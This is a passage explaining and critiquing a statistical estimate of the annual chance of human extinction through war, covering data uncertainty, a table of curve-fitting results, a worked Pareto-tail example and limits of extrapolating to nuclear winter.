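The older figures are very uncertain. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that the records for 1400 include only 3 to 5 percent of the true deaths, and called his own corrections not much better than a wild guess. Those corrections move the deadliest years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

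Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years and used each to estimate the annual chance of a conflict that kills everyone. The estimates ranged from zero to implausibly high.

| Method | Annual chance of extinction through conflict |
|---|---|
| Median of all the curves | 0 |
| Pareto curve fitted to only the 32 deadliest years | About 1 in 110 billion |
| Stephen Clare's earlier estimate, from different data | About 1 in 8,000 |
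| Generalised Pareto curve | About 1 in 2,900 |
| Near the top of the range (95th percentile) | About 1 in 20 |

The highest figure can't be right, because at that rate humanity would have had about one chance in 28 trillion of surviving from 1400 to 2000. Grilo puts most weight on the Pareto curves fitted to the deadliest years, and concludes that the risk is astronomically low, barring extraordinary evidence to the contrary.

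A Pareto curve shows why the answers differ so much. Under it, the chance that a year's deaths exceed a share *x* of humanity is proportional to

1 / *x*^α

where α controls how quickly large wars become rare. Suppose, as the data roughly suggest, that conflict kills 1 percent of humanity in one year out of 600. Killing 100 percent means multiplying the deaths by 100, so the chance falls by a factor of 100^α. If α is 1, the annual chance of extinction is 1 in 60,000. If α is 2, it is 1 in 6 million, and if α is 3, it is 1 in 600 million. A modest disagreement about the shape of the curve changes the answer ten-thousandfold, and no observed war is anywhere near large enough to settle it.

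The method also assumes that an extinction-level war would be a bigger version of the wars in the data. A nuclear winter would kill mostly by cutting off food worldwide, which no war has done. Only 55 of the 601 years came after the first atomic bombs, and no two countries fought a nuclear war in that time. Grilo replies that weapons also improved a great deal between 1400 and 2000 without making the largest wars more deadly than the pattern suggests. That is a good reason not to assume that every new weapon threatens extinction, but it is less persuasive about a weapon that could kill several billion people within two years, because that death toll would far exceed any used to fit the curve.

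Data on war deaths are most informative about people whose aims fell short of human extinction. Nearly everyone in the data who started a war wanted territory, power, revenge or safety, and had reason to stop once they had won or could not continue. Their wars are therefore a poor guide to an accident that spreads by itself or to an adversary who would keep going until nobody was left.
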